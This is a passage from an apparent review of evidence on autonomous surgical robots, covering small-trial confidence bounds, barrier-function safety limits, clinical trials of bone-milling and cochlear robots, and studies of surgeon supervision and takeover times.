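SRT-H succeeded in all eight trials, which puts the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 31%. Kim and colleagues' "100% success rate" is therefore consistent with a robot that fails in almost a third of operations. Bringing the bound below 1% would take 299 consecutive successes, or 473 trials if one of them failed. Bringing it below 0.1% would take 2,995 consecutive successes.

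The table applies the same reasoning to the main experiments, accounting for any failures. ArthroCut's 86% corresponds to six successes in seven.

| Experiment | Task and tissue | Completed | What people did | Comparator | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR (2022) | Bowel join in live pigs | 4 of 4 | Chose and adjusted the suture plan | Manual keyhole surgery | 53% |
| SRT-H (2025) | Clipping and cutting on pig gallbladders ex vivo | 8 of 8 | Loaded clips, changed tools | One surgeon, without real clips or cuts | 31% |
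| Yee and colleagues (2026) | Appendix removal in live rabbits | 3 of 4 | Placed instruments, signalled each phase, finished one case | None | 75% |
| ArthroCut (2026) | Six bone cuts on an artificial knee | About 6 of 7 | Set up the bench test | Other models | 52% |

These bounds measure only how much could be learned about reliability from so few trials, so they do not rank the robots. The rabbit experiment has the worst figure in the table, but it is the most impressive of the recent results because the robot cut living tissue.

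Counting each of the 17 steps SRT-H performed on eight gallbladders as a separate success does not lower the upper bound on its failure rate per operation. With n as 136 instead of eight, the bound for a single step falls to 2.2%. But the patient needs all 17 steps to go well, and a robot that fails 2.2% of steps fails in 31% of operations, the same bound that eight successful operations give. The calculation also treats steps on the same organ as independent, although a gallbladder with a hidden duct would make several of them harder at once.

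The formula assumes that trials are independent and that they represent the patients on whom surgeons would use the robot. Laboratory trials seldom meet either condition. Yee and colleagues ran all four operations on one day with one set of equipment, so a faulty or lucky setup could have affected the results for every animal. SRT-H was tested on the same kind of pig tissue it was trained on. The true uncertainty about human patients is therefore larger than 31%, but no formula can show by how much.

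Before experimenting on a live rabbit, Yee and colleagues compared 31 designs in a simulator and picked the best, which completed the approach to the appendix in 81% of 16 episodes. That figure is probably somewhat inflated by chance, because they chose the design for its high score. They dealt with this properly by testing the chosen design again on a real robot with a rabbit cadaver.

### Completing the task and doing it safely

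Most demonstrations count completed tasks, which can hide dangerous behaviour along the way. For example, a robot can knock something over while putting a pot on the burner, and the attempt still counts as a success. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI that controls physical machines, describes a benchmark that checks simulated robots against safety rules throughout each attempt. Policies that completed more than 90% of tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18–28% of episodes. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38–56% of the successful attempts broke at least one rule.

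The surgical equivalent would be a clip in the right place and a small burn on the bowel beside it. A report of eight successes would not mention the burn unless somebody had looked for it. Counting only violations is no better because, as Yee and colleagues point out, a robot that does nothing commits none. In their simulator, a general medical-robotics model pushed an instrument dangerously far out of place in only two of 16 episodes, but never completed the approach to the appendix.

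Developers often judge a new model by how closely its predicted movements match a surgeon's recorded ones. As Yee and colleagues let more of the neural network adapt during training, this match improved steadily, but the share of simulated episodes with a dangerous displacement rose from 6% to 69%. Leaving out a correction for sensor delays also improved the match, but cut successful lifts from 81% to 19%. A manufacturer that retrained a robot under a predetermined change control plan and tested the new version only on recordings could therefore approve the more dangerous one. This strengthens the case for testing the complete robot, or at least a simulation in which its movements affect what happens next.

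Simulators have their own errors. Shahid and colleagues found only seven studies that had tested the same system both in simulation and on a physical robot. Success rates on the physical robot ranged from 10 percentage points higher to 50 points lower than in simulation. A robot that succeeds in 90% of simulated operations might therefore succeed in 40% of real ones, and seven studies are too few to predict which tasks will have the largest drop. This weakens the case for replacing animal tests with simulated operations, which is one of the issues industry has asked the FDA to clarify.

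### A limit that software can enforce

Methods exist for keeping a learning robot within hard limits, but surgical researchers rarely use them. In Shahid and colleagues' review, fewer than 3% of applied studies reported explicit safety constraints, formal verification (a mathematical proof that software meets its specification) or evaluation designed around regulatory requirements. That is at most six studies, even if all 220 in the review count as applied. The search ended in March 2026, and the studies differed too much for a pooled analysis, but neither limitation is likely to mean that the true share is large.

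One of the methods they name is the control barrier function. An engineer defines a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of safety. For a needle near a blood vessel, h could be the distance to the vessel minus a margin of 2 millimetres. The software then allows only movements that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive number that sets how cautious the robot must be. The inequality limits how fast the needle may use up its remaining room. With α at 2 per second, a needle 12 millimetres from the vessel has 10 millimetres of room and may approach at up to 20 millimetres a second. At 3 millimetres from the vessel it may approach at only 2 millimetres a second, and at the margin it may not approach at all. Under this rule h can shrink no faster than h(0)e^(−αt), which never falls to zero, so a needle that starts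 outside the margin stays outside it.

The rule works with any policy that steers the needle. The policy proposes a movement, and the filter passes it on if it satisfies the inequality. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest movement that does. A regulator could check the filter, a short piece of code, separately from the neural network.

The proof holds only if the measurements are accurate. A camera that places the vessel 3 millimetres from its true position would exceed the margin. If the patient's breathing or an assistant pulling on the tissue moves the vessel, the robot may have no movement available that keeps the required distance. Delay also reduces the margin. The arms in the rabbit experiment began to respond 85 milliseconds after a command, and a needle moving at 20 millimetres a second covers 1.7 millimetres in that time. Engineers can allow for such errors with a wider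 margin, but too wide a margin would keep the robot from reaching the vessel it has to clip.

A barrier function also protects only what someone has defined. It can keep a needle out of an artery whose position is known, but it cannot distinguish the common bile duct from the cystic duct.

### Do general-purpose models respect a robot's limits?

Some developers hope to give robots broader judgement by having a large AI model do the planning. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether such models understand physical safety. Eide and Holt describe its three parts. In one, models use text, images or video to judge how severe an injury could be. In another, they must detect danger developing in a video. The third gives a model the limits of a particular robot body, such as its reach and the force it may apply, and checks whether the model's answers stay within them. The violation rates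 of 30% or more among 2025 models came from this third part.

The models did better with text than with video or action, although surgery relies more on the latter two. The smaller models that can run on the robot scored lower than large ones run in a data centre. A hospital would therefore have to choose between a higher-scoring model that depends on a network connection and a lower-scoring one that does not.

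Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that Google's July 2026 planning model is better than its predecessor and other frontier models at following physical constraints and noticing people nearby. The model stopped a humanoid robot when a person came close and let it resume only when the area was clear. A surgical team would need to know how often the best model still breaks a limit, which a ranking does not show.

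Other results for the same model suggest that everyday robotics is far from the timing precision that surgery needs. Given a video frame, the model correctly identified which fifth of a task the robot had reached in 57.4% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing. Its estimates of when an event happened were off by an average of 0.96 seconds, long enough for a needle moving at 5 millimetres a second to travel almost 5 millimetres.

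*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) extended the benchmark with ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests whether a planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises an impossible task and asks for human help when it is uncertain. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* and HOT-Bot would require similar abilities of a clinical robot. Google released another model in November, which *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents as an advance in dexterity, reliability and safety.

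The models are still not ready for patients. In the model card for its July planner, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells people not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work and lists healthcare as the first example.

### Bleeding, inflammation and unusual anatomy

Animal and laboratory experiments are a good way to show that a task is feasible. Before the rabbit study, an engineer could reasonably have doubted that a policy trained on hand-held instruments would control an electrosurgical tool in a breathing animal. The study's three successes settle that question, and even one would have been enough to show that it can be done.

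Experiments on bench organs are much less informative about the events that make surgery dangerous, because the organs do not bleed or breathe. Kim and colleagues tested SRT-H with red dye in place of blood, and it still performed well although its training had not included that appearance. This tested whether the robot could cope with a change of colour. Blood from a torn artery also hides the tissue and keeps filling the space, and the bleeding has to be dealt with first, so the robot would need a different plan.

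Live animals are closer to real patients, but laboratory animals are usually young and healthy. Surgeons remove an appendix because it is inflamed, which makes it swollen, fragile and often stuck to surrounding tissue. Many patients also have scars from earlier operations. Experiments on healthy rabbits give a robot little exposure to these conditions.

Small studies can easily miss rare anatomy by chance. If one patient in 50 had a duct in an unusual place, a random sample of eight would contain no such patient about 85% of the time. Researchers could instead collect difficult organs on purpose and report them separately. For example, a hundred successes in a row on badly inflamed gallbladders would put the upper bound on the failure rate in such cases at 3%, which would be far more useful to a surgeon than another hundred successes on easy ones. This approach is impractical for harms that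 occur once in several thousand operations. Ruling out a rate of even one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 animals, and no ethics committee is likely to approve that for a single function of a single software version.

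## Studies in patients

Robots have milled bone in patients since 1992, and several randomised trials have tested them, one of which followed people for an average of 13 years. Robots that drill into the inner ear are newer, and studies of them are small and have no comparison group. In all of these studies, the robot carried out a plan that a surgeon had made or approved, and a surgeon finished by hand if the robot could not.

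### Hip replacement

ROBODOC, the first robot in orthopaedic surgery, mills bone to fit an artificial joint, following the surgeon's plan. Its maker became Think Surgical in September 2014 and renamed the robot TSolution One, according to *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty*.

In the first US trial of the ROBODOC surgical robot, surgeons at three centres used either the robot or hand tools, chosen at random, to replace hips. A year later, the 127 hips still under follow-up worked equally well in both groups. The robotic operations took longer and caused more bleeding. The thigh bone broke in three of the manual operations and in none of the robotic ones, but if the method made no difference to the risk, all three fractures would still have fallen in the manual group by chance about 11% of the time.

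*Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement* (Honl, Dierk and colleagues, 2003) reports much less favourable results from a German trial that randomly assigned 154 patients to ROBODOC or manual surgery. The robot had advantages in planning and accuracy, but its patients had longer surgery, more dislocations and more repeat operations. In every repeat operation, surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that keeps the pelvis level when a person stands on one leg. Honl and colleagues believed that muscle damage caused the extra dislocations. Surgeons also had to convert 18% of the robotic attempts to manual operations, according to OrthoEvidence's summary of the trial, *Robotic-assisted hip arthroplasty no better than manual implantation* (2014).

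A comparison of manual surgery with surgery by a second milling robot, CASPAR, suggests the same kind of injury. When patients stood on the operated leg, the pelvis dropped in 61% of those who had robotic surgery and 26% of those who had manual surgery. Injuries like these later led to lawsuits.

The hip trials are the best argument for testing such robots in patients. ROBODOC milled the bone accurately, but patients were still harmed. Those operations would have passed a bench test on a bare thigh bone, which has no muscle to damage.

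### Knee replacement

*Does Robotic-assisted TKA Result in Better Outcome Scores* (2020) reports the results of a far larger trial of total knee arthroplasty (TKA, or knee replacement) in Seoul, where one surgeon operated on 1,406 randomly assigned patients. The robot was ROBODOC, according to the systematic review *Complications and downsides of the robotic total knee arthroplasty*.

After an average of 13 years, the researchers examined 674 patients in each group. Knee scores averaged 93 points after robotic surgery and 92 after manual surgery. The implant had come loose in 2% of each group, and complications were equally common. Even the alignment of the leg was no better with the robot. Because robotic surgery took longer and cost more, the researchers could not recommend its widespread use.

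Some of the statistics in the abstract cannot be right. Knees bent to an average of 125 degrees after robotic surgery and 128 degrees after manual surgery, which is reported in the abstract as no difference (p = 0.321). With the reported spread and 724 knees in each group, a gap of that size would almost never arise by chance. The gap favours manual surgery and is probably too small for most patients to notice, so the main conclusion still holds, but the error makes independent confirmation more important.

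Song, Seon and Lee's randomised trial, *Robot assisted versus Conventional Total Knee Arthroplasty*, followed 155 patients for more than ten years. Robotic surgery left fewer legs badly aligned, but function, complications and implant survival were the same in both groups. *Robot-Assisted Total Knee Arthroplasty Does Not Improve Long-Term Clinical and Radiologic Outcomes* bases its conclusion on a retrospective comparison of 84 robotic and 79 manual knee replacements after nearly 11 years. Earlier research had linked good alignment to longer-lasting implants, so there was reason to expect the robot to help. These results suggest that a robot can improve alignment without improving long-term outcomes for patients.

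The trial of the renamed robot, TSolution One, had a weaker design because it had no manual group. Between February 2017 and December 2018, surgeons at six US centres used the robot to replace knees in 115 patients, whom they followed for up to a year. About 11% of legs ended up more than 3 degrees from the planned alignment, compared with 32% in previously published results. Differences in surgeons, patients and methods of measurement could account for part of that gap. Think Surgical funded the trial, and one of the investigators had a financial interest in the company.

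This trial did handle one aspect of harm well, because the researchers listed seven types of serious injury in advance, including damage to nerves, blood vessels and ligaments. None of these occurred. The researchers attributed one other event, a metal pin left in a knee, definitely to the device. But by the formula in the previous section, no serious injuries in 115 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.6%.

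Surgeons abandoned the robot much more often in some series than in others. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* reports that surgeons converted five of the first 100 ROBODOC knee replacements in Frankfurt to manual surgery because of technical problems. The systematic review of complications lists a series of 62 knee replacements with 22 abandoned attempts. Two of these ended during planning, five after anaesthesia but before the incision, five after the surgeon had exposed the joint, and ten after milling had begun. A single takeover rate does not show this timing, which matters because a patient loses little if the robot fails during planning, while a surgeon who takes over halfway through milling has to work with a partly cut bone.

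### Drilling into the inner ear

A cochlear implant restores some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve through a thin strip of electrodes inside the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear. Surgeons normally remove a lot of bone behind the ear to reach the cochlea. The HEARO robot instead drills a tunnel 1.8 millimetres wide. The tunnel has to pass through a gap that averages about 2.5 millimetres, next to the nerve that moves the face, so even a perfectly centred drill leaves less than 0.4 millimetres on each side.

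*Robotic middle ear access for cochlear implantation* (Caversaccio, Wimmer and colleagues, 2019) reported the first use of a robot to drill as far as the middle ear. The study had six patients, and the surgeon opened the inner ear by hand. In *First Study in Men Evaluating a Surgical Robotic Tool* (Topsakal, Heuninck and colleagues, 2022), the robot did both steps in 25 adults in Belgium. One surgeon performed all the operations, and there was no comparison group. Some authors worked for the companies that make the robot and the implant.

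The surgeon marks the nerves and other structures on a scan and sets the drill's path. The software checks that the path stays at least 0.4 millimetres from the facial nerve. The robot drills to within 3 millimetres of the nerve and stops. The surgeon puts a metal rod in the tunnel, takes another scan and confirms that the drill is on course. As the robot drills past the nerve, the team stimulates it electrically at five points, half a millimetre apart, as a separate check on the distance.

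For the inner ear, the robot changes to a burr 1 millimetre wide. The surgeon cannot continuously see the burr's tip, so she or he follows a graph of the force on it and confirms when it touches the bone and when it breaks through. The robot slows its advance if the force reaches 2 newtons, and stops at the planned depth. The surgeon inserts the electrodes by hand.

The surgeon abandoned the robot in three of the 25 operations, all at the second scan. In one, the path predicted from the scan was too close to the nerve. In the other two, the images were too poor for the software to confirm the path, although a later check on another computer showed that one path had been safe. The 12% takeover rate therefore reflects caution as well as failure, and omitting the second scan would have lowered the rate but increased the risk.

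In the remaining 22 patients, the surgeon inserted every electrode except one, which had to stay outside the cochlea. Nobody had facial weakness. One patient's eardrum tore when the surgeon lifted it to check the robot's work, but it healed after an immediate repair. The head clamp left pressure marks on some patients and caused temporary hair loss in one. Topsakal and colleagues describe these problems but also write that follow-up showed no adverse events, so the number of harms depends on how "adverse event" is defined.

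Conventional surgery injures the facial nerve in fewer than 1% of patients. None of the 22 patients in this study had such an injury, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to 13%, so it does not establish that the robot is as safe. The accuracy measurements are more informative. The drill's average error near the facial nerve was 0.12 millimetres, well within the 0.4-millimetre margin. Even so, 22 operations are too few to estimate reliably how often a rare, large error would occur.

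The results also apply only to patients with suitable anatomy. Of 32 patients whose scans the team checked, six were ineligible, mostly because the path would have run too close to the nerve or the ear canal. These distance limits are a good example of an operating envelope, because another hospital could apply them to its own patients.

Topsakal and colleagues noted that in 20 of the 22 completed cases, a device that simply pushed at a preset force and speed could have inserted the electrodes. *Early Clinical Experience With Robot-Assisted Electrode Insertion in Cochlear Implantation* (David, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of a motorised device for this step in 50 consecutive adults in Toronto. The device advances the electrodes very slowly, which is meant to avoid sudden changes in force and pressure that could destroy remaining hearing. Because the study was retrospective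 and had no comparison group, it can show that a hospital can fit the device into its routine, but not that more patients keep their hearing.

### Fixed plans and learned models

Two 2026 reviews seem to disagree about whether autonomous surgical systems have been studied in patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* (Petrella and Rizzo, 2026) states that nobody has reported a clinical investigation of autonomous surgical AI in patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) cites the HEARO study as an early example of autonomous robotics reaching patients.

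The first statement appears to come from an older review, *Intraoperative Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Robotic Surgery* (Vasey, Lippert and colleagues, 2022), which found 129 studies, none of them clinical investigations in humans. Of these, 116 used simulations or artificial materials, nine used animal or other organic tissue outside the body, and four used live pigs. Petrella and Rizzo include this review in their table of studies and describe much the same kinds of experiment.

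Vasey and colleagues counted a system as AI only if its main decisions relied on machine learning. HEARO did not qualify because it follows a line that a surgeon has drawn on a scan. The HEARO study appeared two months before their search ended in May 2022, so timing does not explain its absence. Both 2026 reviews are therefore right, each about different machines, but Petrella and Rizzo's wording is broader than the evidence behind it and nearly four years out of date.

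Later evidence differs only slightly. In a search that ran to March 2026, Shahid and colleagues found no robot trained by trial and error working by itself in a patient. The learned model in Moon Surgical's Maestro only helps to aim a camera.

Most of the autonomy that surgeons already accept is fixed. Gumbs and colleagues acknowledge that the autonomy of eye lasers, bone mills and radiosurgery is "programmed rather than learned". The AquaBeam prostate robot is similar. According to Khanna and colleagues, the surgeon defines the contours, angle and depth of the cut, and the robot cannot operate outside them.

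A surgeon can inspect a fixed plan before the robot touches the patient. SRT-H, the robot that clipped pig gallbladders, issues itself a new instruction every three seconds, and nobody can approve those in advance. The knee trials, regardless of their size, therefore provide very little evidence about whether a robot like SRT-H would be safe in patients.

### The IDEAL framework

The IDEAL framework sets out the order in which researchers should gather evidence on a new surgical technique. Its name comes from its stages: idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. It dates from 2009, and *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* (Marcus, Ramirez, Khan and colleagues, 2024) adapted it for robots. The table lists the stages, as described in *The IDEAL framework in neurosurgery* and by Vasey and colleagues, and the studies that best fit each one.

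| Stage | Purpose | Patient studies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bench, simulator and animal tests | None |
| 1, idea | First use, in fewer than ten carefully selected patients | Caversaccio and colleagues; the first three HEARO patients |
| 2a, development | Refining the procedure in a small, selected group | The later HEARO patients; David and colleagues |
| 2b, exploration | Learning how it works for different surgeons and hospitals | The US trial of TSolution One |
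| 3, assessment | Comparison with the best current treatment | The ROBODOC hip trials; the Seoul knee trial; Song and colleagues |
| 4, long-term study | Monitoring in routine use | None of these, although the knee trials had long follow-up |

The studies fit these stages only approximately. David and colleagues reviewed past cases, whereas the framework favours studies planned in advance. The Seoul trial was randomised, as in stage 3, but involved only one surgeon, so its results may depend heavily on that surgeon's skill with each method.

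*Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a SAGES white paper, reports that Marcus and colleagues recommend testing a robot's AI first by itself, then in simulators, and only then in patients. Studies in several hospitals should follow, partly to decide which patients and procedures a later trial should include. IDEAL Collaboration's *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (2024) says that a robot with AI needs continuous evaluation because a single assessment will not stay valid as the robot changes. It also says evaluators should consider surgeons, patients and the health system as well as the device.

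Surgeons have sometimes adopted robots before the evaluation stages were complete. By 1998, surgeons in Germany had used ROBODOC for 900 hip replacements, but Honl and colleagues did not publish their trial of it until 2003. Hand-driven robots show a similar pattern. *Evaluation status of current and emerging minimally invasive robotic surgical platforms* found that most platforms had reached only stages 0 to 2b. Only Intuitive's had been fully evaluated, after more than 20 years on the market.

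### How close the studies come to standards-grade evidence

A regulator would need these results to meet six criteria before turning them into a pass-or-fail requirement. The table compares four of the main studies against those criteria. The figures for rare harm are the highest true rates compatible with seeing no cases in the robotic group.

| Criterion | Honl and colleagues (ROBODOC, hip) | Seoul trial (ROBODOC, knee) | US trial (TSolution One, knee) | Topsakal and colleagues (HEARO, inner ear) |
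|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined operating envelope | Partly: one type of implant | Partly: nobody over 65 | Yes: limits on weight and deformity | Yes: minimum distances to nerves |
| Comparator | Yes, randomised | Yes, randomised | Published results only | None |
| Harm measure set in advance | Compared dislocations and repeat operations | Yes: listed complications | Yes: seven serious injuries | Yes: facial nerve damage |
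| Recorded takeovers | 18% | None in the abstract | None in the abstracts | 3 of 25, with reasons |
| Bound on rare harm | About 4% | 0.4% | 2.6% | 13% |
| Independent replication | Similar muscle weakness with another robot | Two smaller studies agree on function | Trials of the older ROBODOC only | An earlier study covered only the first step |

None of the four studies meets every criterion. The Seoul trial comes closest, but it does not report takeovers, so it cannot show how reliable the robot was. If the surgeon often abandoned the robot and finished well by hand, the patients' good results would be partly due to the surgeon. HEARO recorded takeovers clearly but included far too few patients.

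Useful takeover records are the easiest of the missing items to supply. Investigators would need to record when and why each takeover happened and whether it harmed the patient. They should also keep patients whose operations were converted in the robotic group when comparing results, because otherwise the robot's results may exclude the most difficult operations. One obstacle is that trials do not share a definition of conversion, so a planned stop at a scan in one study and a breakdown during milling in another can both count.

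It is much harder to put an upper limit on the rate of rare harms. *Health technology assessment of surgical robots* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) explains why large randomised trials of surgical robots are unusual. Surgeons cannot be blinded to the method they are using, patients often have strong preferences, results change as surgeons gain experience, and trials are expensive and slow compared with the pace at which robots change. The Seoul surgeon performed the trial's last operation in 2008, but the results appeared in 2020, six years after the manufacturer had renamed the robot. A new version can also undermine replication, because a second team may not be testing the same machine.

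Manufacturers can reasonably reply that the FDA often clears moderate-risk devices without a clinical trial because it considers bench tests and similarity to an existing device sufficient. For a small change to a familiar robot, a trial could take years and reveal nothing that a bench test had missed.

The reply is weaker for a robot that removes tissue. Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application*, a copy of the FDA record, lists the robot in class II and describes a tool that "precisely implements the presurgical software plan". Bench tests can support that claim about accuracy. With the bone-milling robots, however, accurate cutting was accompanied by torn muscles in hip operations and no lasting benefit in knee operations. A manufacturer should therefore need patient data at least when the robot changes how surgeons reach the tissue, or when the manufacturer claims that greater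 accuracy will help patients. Khanna and colleagues similarly want regulators to set a clear route to clinical trials that emphasises patient outcomes.

Think Surgical ran a US trial to obtain authorisation for its knee application, so the moderate-risk route does not rule out patient studies. Lee and colleagues found that the other two level 3 robots, ARTAS for hair transplantation and Mona Lisa for prostate biopsy, also have clinical testing data on record, but each needs its own measure of harm. For hair transplantation, a useful measure would be the share of follicles the robot damages. For biopsy, it would include infections and missed cancers.

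Robots that draw blood are rare in hospitals, although *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* dates the launch of one, Veebot, to 2009 and grades it level 3. Neither fact shows how often it misses veins or injures nerves. Companies such as Vitestro, which makes a newer blood-drawing robot, can measure rare harm much more easily than makers of bone-milling robots can. A clinic that took blood from 200 people a day could observe 3,000 robotic draws in three working weeks. If a particular injury never occurred in those draws, that would be enough to show that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000.

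## Experiments on human supervision

Most rules for autonomous surgical robots rely on a clinician to watch the robot and stop it when something goes wrong. Few experiments have tested surgeons in that role. The best evidence comes from studies of surgeons watching recorded operations, clinicians using AI advice and drivers taking back control of automated cars, so much of it applies to surgery only by analogy.

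In the August 2026 talk, Agler listed the risks that autonomy can add to a medical device:

- The machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it.
- Clinicians may show automation bias.
- Users with less to do may lose awareness of the patient or the device, and so be less able to step in.
- They may distrust and reject automation that works.
- The machine may fail to adapt to unusual anatomy or a change in the patient's condition.

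Any of these can lead to direct harm, such as uncontrolled bleeding. Agler called automation bias "well-documented across healthcare AI" but gave no figures for any of the risks.

### Watching for an error

Ryu, Kamada and colleagues (2026), in *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, asked 150 surgeons to watch five clips of keyhole bowel surgery, each two to three minutes long, and click when they saw an injury happen. Three clips showed real injuries, two to a ureter (the tube from the kidney to the bladder) and one to the pancreas. Of the 75 surgeons who watched plain video, 17 recognised the first ureteral injury and 21 recognised the second. Only four recognised the first, and three the second (about 5% each time), during the 10 or 18 seconds in which the surgeon on screen was causing the damage. The pancreatic injury was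 easier to recognise, and 53 surgeons did so, 24 of them while it was happening.

These were hard cases. The operating surgeons had missed all three injuries at first, and two were found only after the operation. The viewers also could not rewind or move the camera. But they knew that some clips contained an injury, and they had to concentrate for minutes, not hours. Someone supervising a robot that nearly always succeeds may well be less alert than these viewers were.

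Viewers of the plain video also reported an injury in 9% of viewings of one injury-free clip and 20% of viewings of the other. If a supervisor recognised 28% of ureter injuries and wrongly stopped 9% of uneventful dissections, then over 1,000 dissections, 10 of which injured the ureter, they would catch about three injuries and stop the robot needlessly about 90 times. A needless stop matters little if the robot can resume, but more if the surgeon has to finish by hand.

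The other 75 surgeons saw the same clips with software colouring the ureter or pancreas. They recognised 40% and 51% of the ureter injuries, but only about 20% while the injury was happening. False reports did not change significantly. Anaut, which makes the software, is among the study's listed affiliations.

*Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* reports that surgeons at a console also tend to block out the rest of the room, and that bedside staff with less to do can become disengaged. This evidence comes from robots that surgeons control by hand. An autonomous robot would leave the surgeon with less to do as well, so the surgeon could also become disengaged.

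Experiments with autonomous surgical assistants have mostly measured whether the assistant makes the work easier or faster. The user studies in the 2025 review *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* chiefly report workload, completion time and usability. In *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery*, for example, surgical tasks went faster and felt less mentally demanding when a robot handled the suction. In *AutoCam* (2025), six people reported more frustration with an autonomous camera than with a fixed one, but no difference in workload was statistically significant.

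Lower workload could help a surgeon watch more carefully or cause their attention to drift. These studies cannot show which, because the researchers did not plant errors and count how many the surgeon caught. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* notes that researchers in this field rarely assess handovers.

### Taking over after an alarm

A robot that detects when it is failing can ask for help, so the surgeon does not have to notice the problem first. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (Thompson, Koe and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a da Vinci research robot that pulled pieces of chicken and beef into a target shape. The robot succeeded in all 20 trials that resembled its training, but in only one of 15 that did not.

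In one experiment, a robot ran five versions of its neural network at once. If the disagreement between them did not shrink enough after the first movement, a person took over using the console. In 40 further trials, the robot working alone failed 21 times. A handover rule based on disagreement about position reduced the failures to two, but needlessly requested a person in four of the 19 trials where the robot would have succeeded. Adding disagreement about rotation to the rule reduced the failures to one but raised the needless requests to nine.

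Thompson and colleagues compare such rules by the quantity

missed failures + P × needless requests

where P is the chance that a needless request distracts the supervisor enough to cause a failure elsewhere. On their figures, the stricter rule is better if P is below 20%, because it prevents one failure at the price of five more interruptions. For a surgeon supervising a single robot, P should be well below that. It could be higher for someone supervising several robots or also looking after another patient.

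The experiment did not report how long the person took to assume control. The closest measurement is in *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover* (Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues, 2025), which used a da Vinci console for a driving task. Fifteen licensed drivers typed a text message while a simulated car drove itself. An alarm then sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian, who in half of the scenarios was safely on the pavement. The drivers took an average of 2.7 to 2.8 seconds to first move the controls, which left almost no time to steer or brake.

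Drivers who responded faster did not have significantly fewer collisions. Those who knew more about their surroundings had significantly fewer in the last two of the four scenarios, but the link was not statistically significant across all four. If the same holds in surgery, an alarm should show the surgeon what has gone wrong as well as make a noise. A surgeon already watching the screen should respond sooner than a driver who is texting, but may have a harder decision to make.

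*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a systematic review of driving studies, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers respond faster in urgent situations and more slowly when doing a mentally demanding task. In *Human-Machine Collaboration for Automated Vehicles via an Intelligent Two-Phase Haptic Interface* (2020), a two-phase handover guided by touch cut the takeover time from about 8 seconds to 4.4.

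Surgeons must also know what to do once they have control. In *Robotic Malfunction Checklist*, Desir, Gopal and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 31 surgeons and trainees to handle simulated da Vinci faults with or without a checklist. The checklist cut the time to resolve the third fault by 43%. This is good evidence for keeping a checklist in the operating room, although it is easier to recognise a fault in a robot the surgeon controls than to notice that an autonomous robot is working smoothly on the wrong structure.

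Separate software can also monitor the robot. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor on successful runs so that it would flag any run that looked different. They tested it on four tasks, including picking up a needle and pulling back artificial tissue. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor detected 306 of 320 failures and raised a false alarm in two of 80 successful runs. With a fixed camera, it detected only 46% of failures, so its performance with an ordinary endoscope is uncertain.

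The average detection delay with the wrist camera was 0.98 seconds. Detection took longest, 3.44 seconds, when the needle started in an unfamiliar position. Supervisors would therefore get the least warning in the kind of situation where a robot that relies on learned behavior is most likely to need intervention.

### How far the tool moves before it stops

Put in terms of distance, the earlier condition that the surgeon must have time to stop the robot becomes:

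v × t + s < D

Here v is the tool's speed, t is the time from the first visible sign of the error until braking starts, s is the distance the tool travels while braking, and D is its distance from the structure when the error becomes visible. If v is 5 millimetres a second and t is 1.5 seconds, the tool travels 7.5 millimetres before braking starts. If it needs another 0.5 millimetres to stop, the surgeon can protect only structures more than 8 millimetres away. The 1.5 seconds is illustrative because none of these experiments measured how fast surgeons stop an autonomous robot.

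| Arrangement | Speed | Delay | Travel before braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon watching with a stop control | 5 mm/s | 1.5 s | 7.5 mm |
| The same surgeon, slower tool | 1 mm/s | 1.5 s | 1.5 mm |
| Distracted supervisor responding to an alarm | 5 mm/s | 2.7 s | 13.5 mm |
| Monitor that stops the robot itself | 5 mm/s | 0.98 s | 4.9 mm |
| Monitor that alerts the surgeon, who stops the robot | 5 mm/s | 2.48 s | 12.4 mm |
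| No-go zone around a known structure | 5 mm/s | 0.085 s | 0.4 mm |
| Approval before each 2 mm step | 5 mm/s | None, if the step goes as planned | At most 2 mm |

The delay for the distracted supervisor comes from the driving experiment at the da Vinci console, and the delay for the monitor comes from Huang and colleagues. The delay for the no-go zone is the lag in the arms that removed rabbits' appendixes. These are all averages or single values, but a safety limit should allow for slow responses. With the monitor's 3.44-second delay, for example, the tool would travel 17 millimetres.

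Slowing the tool is the simplest change, and it usually also shortens the stopping distance. However, at 1 millimetre a second, a 60-millimetre cut would take a minute instead of 12 seconds, and slowing down does not help if nobody notices the error. Most of Ryu's surgeons failed to identify the first ureter injury within 10 seconds, and even at this slower speed a tool would move 10 millimetres in that time.

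A no-go zone can protect tissue without relying on human reaction time, but it cannot protect a ureter that neither the surgeon nor the software has recognised.

### Approving each step

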